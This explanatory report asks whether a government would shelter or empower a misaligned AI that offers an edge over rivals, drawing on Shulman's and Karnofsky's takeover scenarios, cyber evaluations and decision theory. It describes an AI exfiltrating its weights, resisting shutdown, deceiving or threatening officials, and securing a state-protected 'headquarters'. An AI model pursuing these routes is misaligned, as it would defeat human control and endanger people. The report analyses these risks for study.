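# Would a state accept an AI's offer of advantage over its geopolitical rivals?

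## What is being claimed, and who first argued it?

Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have argued that an AI system could escape shutdown by making itself useful to a government. For example, a company in California discovers that one of its AI systems has been working against its instructions, and the United States government orders the company to delete every copy. One copy is already running on servers the company does not control. It offers officials in a rival country weapons designs, cyber-attacks and research that would bring their country level with the United States, or past it, in exchange for data centres, electricity and protection from American attack. The claim is that some government would accept. No such offer has come to light, so the arguments on both sides rest on reasoning, analogy and exercises.

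### The terms

A *misaligned* AI pursues goals that its developers or operators did not intend. A *rogue* AI acts outside the control of its developer and of any authorised operator. A system can be misaligned for a long time without going rogue. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) worry that such a system, working inside a government agency with legitimate access to classified material, could do damage with permissions it already holds.

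Papers differ in how they use the word "rogue". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies it to any system that pursues goals against human interests, which is closer to what "misaligned" means here. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on American defence, reserves it for AI outside human control. It treats such an AI as a possible new class of threat actor, since defence planners have traditionally prepared for states and groups of people. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on countries without a leading AI developer, cites a July 2026 BBC report with a headline saying that OpenAI's AI "went rogue" and launched a cyber-attack.

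A trained model consists of its *weights*, a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough *compute* (chips, data centres and electricity) can run it. *Exfiltration* is the copying of those weights out of the developer's systems, by a thief or the model itself. *Containment* is any effort to shut an AI down, isolate it or deny it compute. A *sponsor state* is a government that gives such an AI compute, protection or freedom of action in return for its services.

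A government can become a sponsor by *sheltering* an AI that other states are trying to shut down, as in the case above, or by *empowering* an AI it already runs, lifting restraints so that it can deliver an advantage over a rival. Sheltering sounds more exotic and requires a government to take in something another country has declared dangerous, while empowering requires only that officials who already trust a system, or need it badly, stop asking for certain checks. Fear of falling behind motivates both, and much of the argument for one also applies to the other.

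### Why an AI would need a state

The argument usually starts from the claim that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger build on Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that self-improving AIs with different aims would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project likewise finds it plausible that a capable misaligned model would resist shutdown.

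Software can't easily resist people, because it runs on hardware in a physical location. Carl Shulman, a researcher who was already writing in 2010 about whether early AIs would cooperate with people, made this point in a 2023 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said there are only so many giant server farms, and people can identify them. An AI that had taken over its own servers could ignore its operators' commands, but somebody could still destroy the building. The AI would stay vulnerable until it had machinery that could keep going without people, or had control of the people.

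Governments have begun to think of AI companies as targets. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which treats AI as an instrument of national power, reports that Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia, Boeing and Palantir among the American companies it considered viable military targets in the Gulf. That warning came from a conflict between states and had nothing to do with rogue AI, but a state willing to threaten a rival's AI suppliers would presumably consider striking a data centre that housed a dangerous AI.

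Money would be of limited use to an AI. Shulman thought it could steal cryptocurrency, as the North Korean government does, and use the proceeds to hire people who did not know who employed them. But he added that nobody builds a nation-scale military by stealing tens of billions of dollars. A state already has territory, power stations, air defences and a recognised right to keep foreigners out. An AI with money would need years to assemble anything similar, and would have to do it unnoticed.

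Turchin and Denkenberger reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. An AI that revolts against its makers has to escape and improve itself at the same time. These tasks conflict, because escape favours a small, agile program that watches the outside world, while self-improvement favours a large one with time to work on itself. Revolting also makes enemies early. An AI that cooperates with its owners avoids both problems, and they expect the most eager owners to be military ones, who want to use the system for power in the outside world. The AI could then turn on its owners after they had won together. The argument implies that a government's own AI has an easier path than one that escapes. This is the empowering case, made some years before its better-known versions.

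Shulman did not think an AI would have to flee, which limits how often a state should be asked to shelter one. An AI that had secretly subverted the servers it was supposed to run on could stay there, appear helpful and let people go on building chips and robots for it. He argued that it might still move early, because humans might uncover it while it waited or a later generation of AI might replace it. So an AI that approaches a foreign government has most likely been caught already, or is acting early to avoid being caught or replaced.

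### Karnofsky's "AI headquarters"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out the need for a safe site in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog, Cold Takes. He began by assuming that AIs of roughly human ability coordinated to overthrow humanity, for whatever reason, and asked whether they could succeed.

Karnofsky's answer relied on the number of AIs, and did not require them to be cleverer than people. Using figures adapted from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed a model that takes about 10^30 computer operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. Whoever owned the training hardware could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. He put that at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's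 working-age population, before the copies had earned any money to rent more machines.

The inputs are guesses, and he said the exercise simplified a good deal. The number of copies that can run scales with the hardware, which matters for a bargain with a state because stealing the weights does not provide a data centre. By the same division, a government that could offer a tenth of the compute would be offering room for about 30 million copies, while a fugitive AI on a few rented servers would have room for almost none.

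That large population would be vulnerable, because if people realised what the AIs were doing, they could attack or switch off the few places where most of the servers stood. So the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", Karnofsky's term for property under their control where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. He suggested several ways to get one. The AIs might recruit human allies, by deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and have them rent property in their own names. They might fake their activity on a company's servers, so that its data centre became the headquarters. Or they might already operate enough drones and other military hardware to defend some territory, or "strike a deal with some government" for help in defending it.

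Karnofsky mentions a government in only half a sentence, as one option among several. But his description of an established AI headquarters best fits one protected by a state. He says it could build up enough destructive power and enough human allies that outsiders would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate today to attack many fairly small countries. Outsiders could see that the AIs there were seeking autonomy and behaving badly in some ways, and still disagree about how serious the threat was. A headquarters inside an existing country would have much of that protection from the start.

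Karnofsky also considered a more cautious world, in which people deliberately run human-level AI on only a tiny share of the available chips, but he did not find it reassuring. He called the idle hardware "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he took from Shulman, because any AI that got loose could copy itself onto whatever machines its allies could buy or rent.

Karnofsky called the whole appendix speculative and did not say why a government would agree to host such a thing. Shulman, whom he thanked for discussing the essay, addressed that question the following year.

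### Shulman's argument

Shulman's case begins with rivalry among states, before any AI escapes. The great powers all have an interest in not being overthrown by AI. But if they distrust each other enough, they end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Advocates in each country say that it must not be left behind, and governments empower AI by authorising it to run industry and then militaries.

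He then turned to the countries that are losing the race. If distrust runs so deep that the leaders skimp on safety, he argued, it is also plausible that lagging powers would "trade quite a lot" for the most advanced AI. This step has gained some support since 2023. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes access to frontier models as a privilege granted by the producing state, and considers dependence on foreign-controlled models a serious security exposure if those models become important to defending critical infrastructure. *AI Sovereignty* draws a comparison with air power: a country that buys fighter aircraft it cannot design or build always relies on a foreign partner. Neither paper is about bargains with a fugitive AI. They show demand for independence, which a government can meet in other ways. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that Chinese companies now lead in releasing models whose weights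 anyone can download, and that these models perform comparably to proprietary ones. A fugitive AI would have to offer something clearly better than the models a government can already download for free.

An AI that controls its own servers can exfiltrate its weights and, in Shulman's words, "offer its services". Spies who steal a weapon design still need engineers who understand it, but this AI would supply both the stolen technology and the expertise to use it. Shulman guessed that the intellectual property it embodied might be worth as much as the planet. That is more a figure of speech than an estimate, but it shows why he thought the inducement could be enormous.

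He supposed that the United States and its allies were in the lead, and named three states that might accept the offer. North Korea was already on bad terms with the rest of the world, and China and Russia were great powers that might be behind. The AI would ask for physical infrastructure and for workers to build robots or server farms that it would control. In return it would provide technology and the power to catch up. The request for control ought to alarm a government considering the offer, because if it merely rented out server space, it could in principle cut off the electricity later.

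Shulman granted that there would be "trust issues" and offered two answers. First, some of what the AI handed over would have immediate benefits that the government could check for itself. Second, the government would have to consider that if it declined, the leading powers would carry on regardless, or some other government or organisation would take the deal. The second answer applies even to a government that thinks the AI is probably lying, provided it also thinks its neighbour might believe the AI.

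Shulman imagined AIs combining these inducements with threats. In his scenario, they could make bioweapons and so deter attack much as a nuclear power does, and they could threaten individual leaders whose movements they had learned by hacking. He also thought an AI that could quickly strengthen its allies' forces would need fewer allies, and he cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire as a precedent.

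### Patel's objection

Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to think that helping an AI build robot armies was a sound strategy, and he hoped that even China or Russia would refuse such a "faustian bargain". But he suggested that the AI might get around this objection by pretending to be a criminal gang that could not rent servers from Amazon, so the host would never know what it had agreed to.

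Shulman replied, "One might hope that," and listed arguments the AI could make. It could say that it had not elected the officials it was supposed to obey, and that it was not intrinsically hostile. It could promise to keep humanity alive, or to give better treatment afterwards to whoever helped it, and this would be "not totally unbelievable" because keeping the promise would require little of the AI. It could add that others might accept if this government did not. The AI would also be a far better negotiator than the best human politician, would probably have read the other side's secrets, and could back its offer with threats.

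Shulman's reply is uneven. A cautious official could weigh the AI's easily made promise and the fear that someone else will accept. The appeal to superhuman negotiating skill is harder to assess because it could explain any decision by any government. Shulman also said later in the conversation that people put up a lot of resistance to persuasion and that none of these tools was a magic weapon. The threats are a somewhat different matter, since a government that gives in because its leaders fear assassination has not been tempted by an advantage over its rivals. Shulman was sketching all the ways an AI might get human help, so it made sense for him to combine them, but this makes it difficult to tell how much the offer would achieve by itself.

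He also did not put a probability on any of it, using only the words "may be willing" and "plausible". These claims are enough to answer Patel's hope that no government could be so foolish, but they fall well short of showing that a particular government would be.

### What has to be true

For the sheltering case to happen, five things have to hold together:

1. An AI exists that is both misaligned and capable enough to matter to a state.
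2. It can reach people with the authority to make a deal.
3. It has something to offer that the state values and cannot easily get elsewhere.
4. The state is willing to accept, knowing roughly what it is dealing with.
5. Other states fail to contain the AI once it has a sponsor.

The argument needs all of these conditions to hold, so doubt about any one of them weakens it. The need for a willing state is easier to meet than it looks, though, because the AI can ask many governments and needs only one with enough compute to agree. In the empowering case, the AI can easily make contact because it already works for the government, and the officials who would normally contain it are the ones loosening its restraints.

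This report assumes that AI systems will become that capable and that misaligned, though this is a technical dispute with a large literature of its own. It also assumes that such a system could contact a state, since a system that capable should have little trouble sending a message to a foreign ministry. The report examines the remaining questions, which concern how governments behave: whether the offer would be valuable, whether a state would be willing to accept it, and whether containment would fail.

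## What could an AI offer a government, and to which governments would it matter most?

An AI is software, so it can directly hand over only information, such as working code, designs, plans and analysis. A government could use some of this immediately, but the rest would require someone to build a factory or launch a satellite first. A government weighing an offer would ask how soon it would benefit, how much it could check before giving anything in return, and how much of the same thing it could get elsewhere.

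### Cyber operations

Hacking is the most plausible opening offer because it needs no factories and produces results within hours or days that a government can check. An AI could give one access to a rival ministry's email as a free sample, and the government's own hackers could confirm the same afternoon that the access was real.

A government can sample an AI's defensive work nearly as easily. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks using several of them to look for configuration errors in a test version of its own research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems. Engineers can check each flaw an AI reports, but they can't easily confirm that it has reported every flaw it found.

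The evidence about current models is also strongest for cyber operations. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second simulation, focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. Both simulated networks were small, and nobody was defending them.

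AISI then spent five months building a harder test network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with automated protection on its machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) stresses that the designers had not deliberately left a way in.

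Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details and had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

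Help Net Security lists AISI's many caveats to the Zero Energy result. No security team, human or AI, was responding to the intrusion. AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his comment that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

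None of this amounts to military superiority. The targets were imitation companies, and recovering an administrator's password doesn't show that an AI could disable an air-defence system that has no internet connection. Access also tends to be temporary, because the victim eventually notices and fixes the flaw. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of using frontier models in its own cyber defence, warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. A government could reasonably infer from AISI's results that an AI would help it spy and steal, but it would need much more evidence to infer that it could win a war with the AI's help.

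AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so a government that opened an account with OpenAI would get a more restricted product. This suggests that an AI with no safeguards, or one that could ignore them, would be offering something a government couldn't get from a commercial subscription.

### Intelligence, targeting and hidden missiles

An AI could also start helping with intelligence work quickly, because governments already collect far more material than their analysts can read. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes how Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. During the liberation of Kherson, this located Russian troops accurately enough for long-range strikes. A more capable AI would presumably do the same work faster and notice more.

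A government could test this too. Analysts could give the AI the raw reports from an old case whose outcome they know and see whether it reaches the right answer. They could also ask it where a particular unit is and send a drone to look. But a realistic test would require the government to show the AI real secrets before knowing whether it works.

The bottleneck here is sensors. An AI can't find a truck that nobody has photographed, and many countries buy their photographs from somebody else. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, recounts how the imaging company Planet Labs withheld its pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request. A government that relied on those pictures could be left without images to analyse, even if its AI were brilliant at analysing them.

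Armed forces also have to absorb what they receive. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in American national security, many of whom considered adoption the decisive problem. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone sitting in front of a feast with his jaw wired shut. This is evidence against the idea that a fugitive AI could transform its host's army within weeks.

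Finding hidden nuclear weapons would be worth much more than any of this. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that no attacker can destroy them all at once. An enemy that could find every one might be able to strike without suffering retaliation, which would come close to the military superiority assumed in the argument.

Learning to detect submarines reliably would also take a long time, even with AI's help. Pruet and colleagues discuss magnetic sensors that might detect a submarine's metal hull, and AI methods for separating that faint signal from background noise. AI might also help discover superconducting materials that would make the sensors practical outside a laboratory, but Pruet and colleagues say nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. They imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. The following decade would then bring a century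 of progress at the old rate, and submarines that navies are ordering now would be exposed for most of their working lives. Even then, someone would have to manufacture the sensors and spread them across an ocean.

Mobile missiles pose a similar problem. Launchers move by road and hide in tunnels or forests, so destroying them takes frequent images from satellites, aircraft or drones, and weapons that arrive before the launcher moves again. AI can shorten the time between the image and the strike, but a government would still need the satellites and the weapons.

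A government would be least able to check an AI's claims where checking matters most. A navy could test a new sensor against its own submarines, and a satellite could confirm the position of one launcher. But if the AI said it had located all 100 of a rival's launchers and had really located 95, the government would learn about the other five only after it had attacked.

### Weapons research

Some weapons research needs materials, and some needs only computers. Code-breaking is the clearest example of the computer-only kind. If an AI found a way to break a common form of encryption, a government could test it within minutes on messages it had encrypted itself, then use it to decrypt foreign traffic that it had intercepted and stored for years, which intelligence agencies call "harvest now, decrypt later". Pruet and colleagues regard AI's growing ability in mathematics as a particular concern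 for encryption, including the newer methods meant to survive quantum computers, though they don't claim that any model has broken one.

They also point out that an AI might not have to steal a weapons secret to reveal it, because some secrets are facts about the physical world that anyone clever enough can rediscover. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. An AI might similarly rediscover the physical principles used in weapons, and guarding the blueprints would then no longer keep those principles secret.

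A government given a weapon design would still have to build the weapon. Even a perfect warhead design requires fissile material, and a better missile engine requires alloys, machine tools and test flights. The government's scientists could check some of the calculations in advance and perhaps run a small experiment, but they would learn whether the whole design worked only after spending years and a great deal of money. Improvements to weapons the country already makes would come sooner. It could install new guidance software on its existing drones after a few weeks of trials.

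### Industrial and scientific growth

The largest benefit AI could offer is faster growth in general, and estimates of it vary widely. Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model by the research group Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years, assuming that AI able to do all human work needs a training run only 2,500 times bigger than any so far. They also quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. In contrast, they quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who fear that AI could slow science by making wrong theories predict well enough that nobody replaces them. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but they say there are very few measurements.

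A government could check early results, such as a better battery material or a more efficient factory schedule, but not a promise about national income in ten years. Growth on that scale needs power stations, mines, chip factories and probably robots, which Shulman expected an AI to ask for in return for its help. By building them, the state would increase its own prosperity and also give the AI a physical base, but it would provide much of what the AI asked for before receiving most of the benefit.

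Shulman's point that a government could check some benefits immediately therefore applies mainly to stolen secrets and repaired networks. Such samples would be real evidence of the AI's ability, but very weak evidence of whether it would deliver the larger benefits honestly.

### How much of a gap the offer closes

For most governments, the AI would have to offer more than they could get from open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are not far behind the frontier. According to Help Net Security, Haigh said that AISI's work suggests a lag of 4 to 6 months, and he expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. AISI's internal evaluations in 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months, so the gap has been shrinking. Chinese companies lead in releasing open-weight models, so the current lag is also a rough guide to how far China trails the United States in this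 field.

This estimate of the gap is rough. Chinese companies may have better models than the ones they release, which would make the true gap smaller. The gap could also have widened again with the later jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, since AISI cautioned that its finding did not predict whether open models would match them. The estimate is also about hacking, and a country could be closer or further behind in other kinds of work.

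The further a country lags behind the leader, the more it would gain from the deal. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. If everyone keeps to that pace, the leader can handle tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long as a country L months behind can. That factor is about 2 for a lag of five months and about 34 for a lag of two years. AISI calls its exponential curve an imperfect model and not a prediction, and the length of a hacking task is a poor measure of national power. But the gap is large enough that a fair amount of error wouldn't erase it. A country with recent models of its own would gain about one doubling from the deal, while a country with nothing comparable would gain several.

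Most countries without a frontier model can download one that is only months old, so their effective lag is much less than two years if they have the chips and engineers to run it. They mainly lack the ability to produce the next model themselves if the free releases stop.

Progress can also be abrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy every time, and the next model succeeded every time, so on that task being one model behind meant having no capability at all. Pruet and colleagues draw the same distinction between gradual and abrupt progress for national power in general. If capabilities improve gradually, a country that is slightly behind can wait. If a small lead suddenly brings a decisive advantage, a few months might decide the outcome, and even a close rival would have a strong reason to accept an AI's offer. Nobody knows yet which of these is right, so it is unclear whether the US–China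 gap is small in practice.

In the gentler case, a government could reasonably wait instead of taking the deal. An AI that escapes with a fixed set of weights loses value over time, because ordinary models will overtake it. If open models will match it in six months, the government is accepting an enormous risk for a six-month advantage. The AI could preserve its value by continuing to improve, but that takes compute, so the deal would also have to include use of the host's data centres.

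### Four kinds of buyer

*The leading state* has the least need for a fugitive AI. The United States is home to the most capable models that AISI has tested, and Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that it has more than five million AI chips. A foreign AI could offer it little that it couldn't build. The temptation would come from its own systems. The government could immediately lift restraints on a model that its agencies already run, using hardware it already has, and this might lengthen its lead or let the agencies use capabilities blocked in the public version.

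*The close rival*, China, has chips, data centres, engineers and companies that can train strong models, so it is the most capable potential host outside the United States. It would gain perhaps half a year in the fields that AISI measures, plus whatever the AI knew about how its American developer had trained it. But because China has its own laboratories, it could get a good part of the benefit by studying the stolen weights on an isolated machine, without giving the AI any freedom. This makes the full bargain less attractive to China than to a country that could only run the weights.

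*Middle powers* depend on foreign suppliers who can cut them off, which gives them a motive largely separate from catching up. Gupta describes how a provider might quietly slow its service down, or replace the best version with an older one, and deny having done so. India already has a similar problem with its Rafale fighter aircraft. France withheld the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons. Officials who have dealt with this kind of dependence would find a powerful AI attractive if it ran on national servers and no foreign company controlled it.

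Their difficulty is that the servers are often foreign. About 90 per cent of India's AI computing runs on American servers, according to Gupta, and the more than 38,000 chips in the government's IndiaAI programme are all foreign. South Korea has committed $75 billion to developing its own AI, but that project also runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. Even a large data centre on a country's soil may belong to a foreign company. The data centres that Iranian drones hit in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the 2026 war, for example, were Amazon's. An AI hiding from the American government would hardly be safe on an American company's machines, and a host that moved it onto its own chips would still depend on foreign suppliers for replacements.

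India's 38,000 chips could still run about 380,000 copies of an AI. This assumes that each copy needs 10^14 operations per second, which is Karnofsky's figure, and that each chip performs roughly 10^15, like Nvidia's H100, and works at full efficiency. That would be an extraordinary research staff for any government. But on the same assumptions, five million American chips could run 50 million copies, about 130 times as many. Pruet and colleagues treat it as an open question whether even a tenfold advantage in compute would let one country make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. A middle power that took the deal might become much stronger than its neighbours but remain far weaker than the United States or China.

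*Isolated states* have the strongest motive to accept. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes a government that has long looked for tools with large effects relative to their cost, and that prefers adapting other people's technology to inventing its own. North Korean IT workers take jobs at foreign AI companies under false identities, and some steal what they find there. Because the country is already under heavy sanctions, it has little normal trade in chips or cloud services to lose by sheltering a fugitive AI.

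North Korea does have substitutes. The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* relays a report by Genians, a South Korean security company, that the state-linked hacking group Kimsuky runs freely available AI on its own machines to write phishing messages and sift through stolen documents. Nobody has independently verified the report. If it is right, a fugitive AI would compete with free software in Pyongyang too, although it could be much more capable than the AI Kimsuky can run, since the group's machines are probably modest.

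It is much less clear what North Korea can offer in return. 38 North gives no count of the country's AI chips, but describes it as short of resources and cut off from ordinary supply chains. Gupta quotes an estimate by two Carnegie Endowment researchers that the United States and China together control 90 per cent of the world's computing power. That leaves 10 per cent for all other countries, including North Korea and Russia, the others on Shulman's list of states likely to accept.

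How much this matters depends on which good the government wants. Hacking is cheap: at $168 per run, a thousand attempts like the median one at Zero Energy would cost $168,000, which a state that steals cryptocurrency could easily afford. Running a model on the state's own hardware would cost a different amount, though, and defenders of real networks would respond. A small host could therefore get espionage and theft from an AI long before it could get a scientific revolution. The AI would be getting a poor bargain, because the host would have room for only a limited number of copies and would have little industry.

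The governments with the most to gain are mostly the ones with the least compute, so an AI looking for the kind of headquarters Karnofsky described would find few governments with both much to gain and enough compute. China is the main exception, and it would become much more willing to accept an AI's offer if it fell further behind or came to believe that a decisive threshold was close. Empowering avoids this mismatch because the United States and China each have both the compute and their own AI systems to run on it.

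## Why would a government accept a deal that might destroy it?

A government that wants what an AI offers must still weigh the chance that the AI will turn on it. The model below illustrates that choice for one government deciding alone. The model is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

### A simple model

Let G be the gain from the deal if the AI keeps its word, D the loss if the AI turns on everyone, and p the chance that it does. If the government refuses, a rival may become dominant. Let L be the loss from that, and r the chance of it. On average, accepting is worth (1 − p)G − pD and refusing is worth −rL, so accepting is better when:

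(1 − p)G + rL > pD

Solving for p, the government does better to accept if p is below (G + rL) / (G + D).

Suppose G is 10, L is 50, D is 1,000 and r is 0.2. Destruction is then twenty times as bad as domination by the rival, and the government sees a one in five chance of domination if it refuses. The formula gives 20/1,010, so the government should accept only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below about 2 per cent. If refusing carried no risk of domination, the threshold would be about 1 per cent.

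The threshold climbs as the rival becomes more frightening. This table gives the highest chance of betrayal that the government would tolerate, with G and D unchanged:

| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 50 | 2% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| L = 200 | 5% | 11% | 19% |
| L = 500 | 11% | 26% | 46% |
| L = 1,000 | 21% | 50% | 90% |

A government that is nearly sure its rival will win, but thinks it could live with the result, would still tolerate only about a 5 per cent chance of betrayal. If it thinks domination would be half as bad as destruction, it would tolerate a 46 per cent chance. In the bottom row, domination is as bad as destruction, so the threshold is roughly r and the government is choosing whichever disaster it considers less likely.

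The model assumes that an AI that keeps its word completely removes the danger from the rival, which favours the deal. If the AI only halved that danger, from 20 per cent to 10, the first threshold would fall from 2 per cent to about 1.5. The model also assumes that refusing keeps a government safe from the AI, which is wrong if another state might accept.

In practice, no official could measure p to within a percentage point or two, yet in the first example a difference that small determines whether the government accepts or refuses. The decision would therefore depend heavily on how leaders feel about risk and their rivals.

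### Falling behind as a loss in itself

Scholars of international relations have long debated whether states care mainly about how well they do (absolute gains) or about how well they do compared with others (relative gains). Suppose a trade agreement would make one country 5 per cent richer and its rival 10 per cent richer. The first country's government would sign if it cared about absolute gains, but might refuse if it cared about relative gains.

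In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) defended the realist side of this argument. Realists hold that states watch each other's power closely because no higher authority protects them. The political scientist Lieshout quotes Grieco as saying that a state will give up even large absolute gains if it expects its partners to gain more.

For a government like this, L is large. It counts a rival's lead as a loss even if the rival never uses it, and even if its own citizens are getting richer. But Grieco's view also gives it a reason to refuse the deal, because the AI would gain data centres and perhaps robots. A leader who applied the relative-gains rule consistently would ask whether the AI was gaining more than the country, and might well conclude that it was. Leaders who saw the AI as a weapon would probably never ask this, since they would count its power as their own.

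*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) uses a formal model to show that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two competitors, but that this effect weakens as the number of competitors grows. This suggests that fear of a rival's lead would matter more between the United States and China than for a middle power with several neighbours to worry about.

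Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states' concern about relative gains comes from the constraints they face, whereas earlier writers had treated it as a fixed preference. If he is right, a government with a secure nuclear deterrent can be fairly relaxed about a rival's progress, but it would become much less relaxed if AI looked likely to reveal where its submarines are.

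Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the argument in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case and that Powell had left out other reasons for caring about relative gains. Snidal answered with another proof. This literature makes it plausible that L is large when two powers compete, but its models don't show how large, or how much risk of destruction a leader would accept to avoid falling behind.

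### Gambling to avoid a loss

The model also relies on leaders comparing average outcomes, which people often fail to do. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and that they take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. *Prospect Theory in International Relations* describes a typical experiment from a 1992 article by Levy. Given a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, 80 per cent of people took the certain money. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing $4,000 to a certain loss of $3,000. The gamble averages a $3,200 gain in the first case and a $3,200 loss in the second, so most people chose the option with the worse average both times.

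A leader who sees the country losing ground may see refusing the AI's offer as a certain loss and accepting it as a gamble that could avoid that loss. A leader of a secure country would see the same offer, with the same odds, as a chance to win something extra, and would be more cautious. An AI or an enthusiastic minister could therefore influence the decision by describing the offer as the last chance to escape decline.

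One part of prospect theory implies that a government would be less likely to accept the deal. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, so a 2 per cent chance of annihilation might feel much larger.

Politicians may not behave like the usual participants in these experiments, so several researchers have tested them directly. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The framing of a choice strongly affected how much risk the politicians took.

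*How politicians make decisions under risk* also found that politicians departed from the standard theory of rational choice, but they were less willing than students to gamble when facing losses. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (2017), an experiment with Dutch members of parliament, similarly found the predicted biases in a somewhat milder form than in other people. But *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2013), which surveyed members of the Bundestag about their attitudes to risk, found them far more risk-loving than average people, and more so than even the self-employed.

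The evidence that framing affects politicians is fairly good, and the evidence on whether they are bolder than other people is mixed, but none of these experiments involved decisions that put a country at stake.

Sheffer and colleagues also found that politicians favor the status quo more than other people do. This should make sheltering less likely, because taking in a foreign AI is a big departure from normal policy. Politicians were also more inclined to keep investing in something that had already cost a lot. This should make empowering more likely, because a government that has spent billions on its own AI would find it hard to stop.

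### Leaders about to lose power

In the Dutch experiment, politicians measured gains and losses more in votes than in policy. A leader has a personal position to protect, and what is good for that position may be bad for the country.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed why a leader might continue a war that well-informed voters would stop. Voters know less than their leader about whether a war was sensible, so they judge it by the result and remove leaders who lose. This discourages reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, a leader who ends it will lose office, while one who fights on might be saved by a victory.

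Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that this can happen even when voters know everything the leader knows. In their model, a better result in a conflict makes the leader's supporters more likely to stay loyal. The leader cares only about staying in office, and can choose a strategy that makes very good and very bad results more likely without changing the average result.

In a slightly simplified version of their model, a leader needs a result of 0.5 to stay in office but is heading for 0.3, and will certainly be removed if nothing changes. A gamble with an even chance of 0.6 or 0 also averages 0.3, but it gives the leader a 50 per cent chance of staying in office. The leader would even prefer a 40 per cent chance of 0.6 and a 60 per cent chance of 0 to certain removal, although this lowers the country's average result to 0.24. A leader heading for 0.7 has no reason to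 take either gamble.

Goemans and Fey's historical example is Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. German leaders expected to lose a long war. They had refused political reform at home, and they feared that a peace without territory or reparations would bring down the monarchy.

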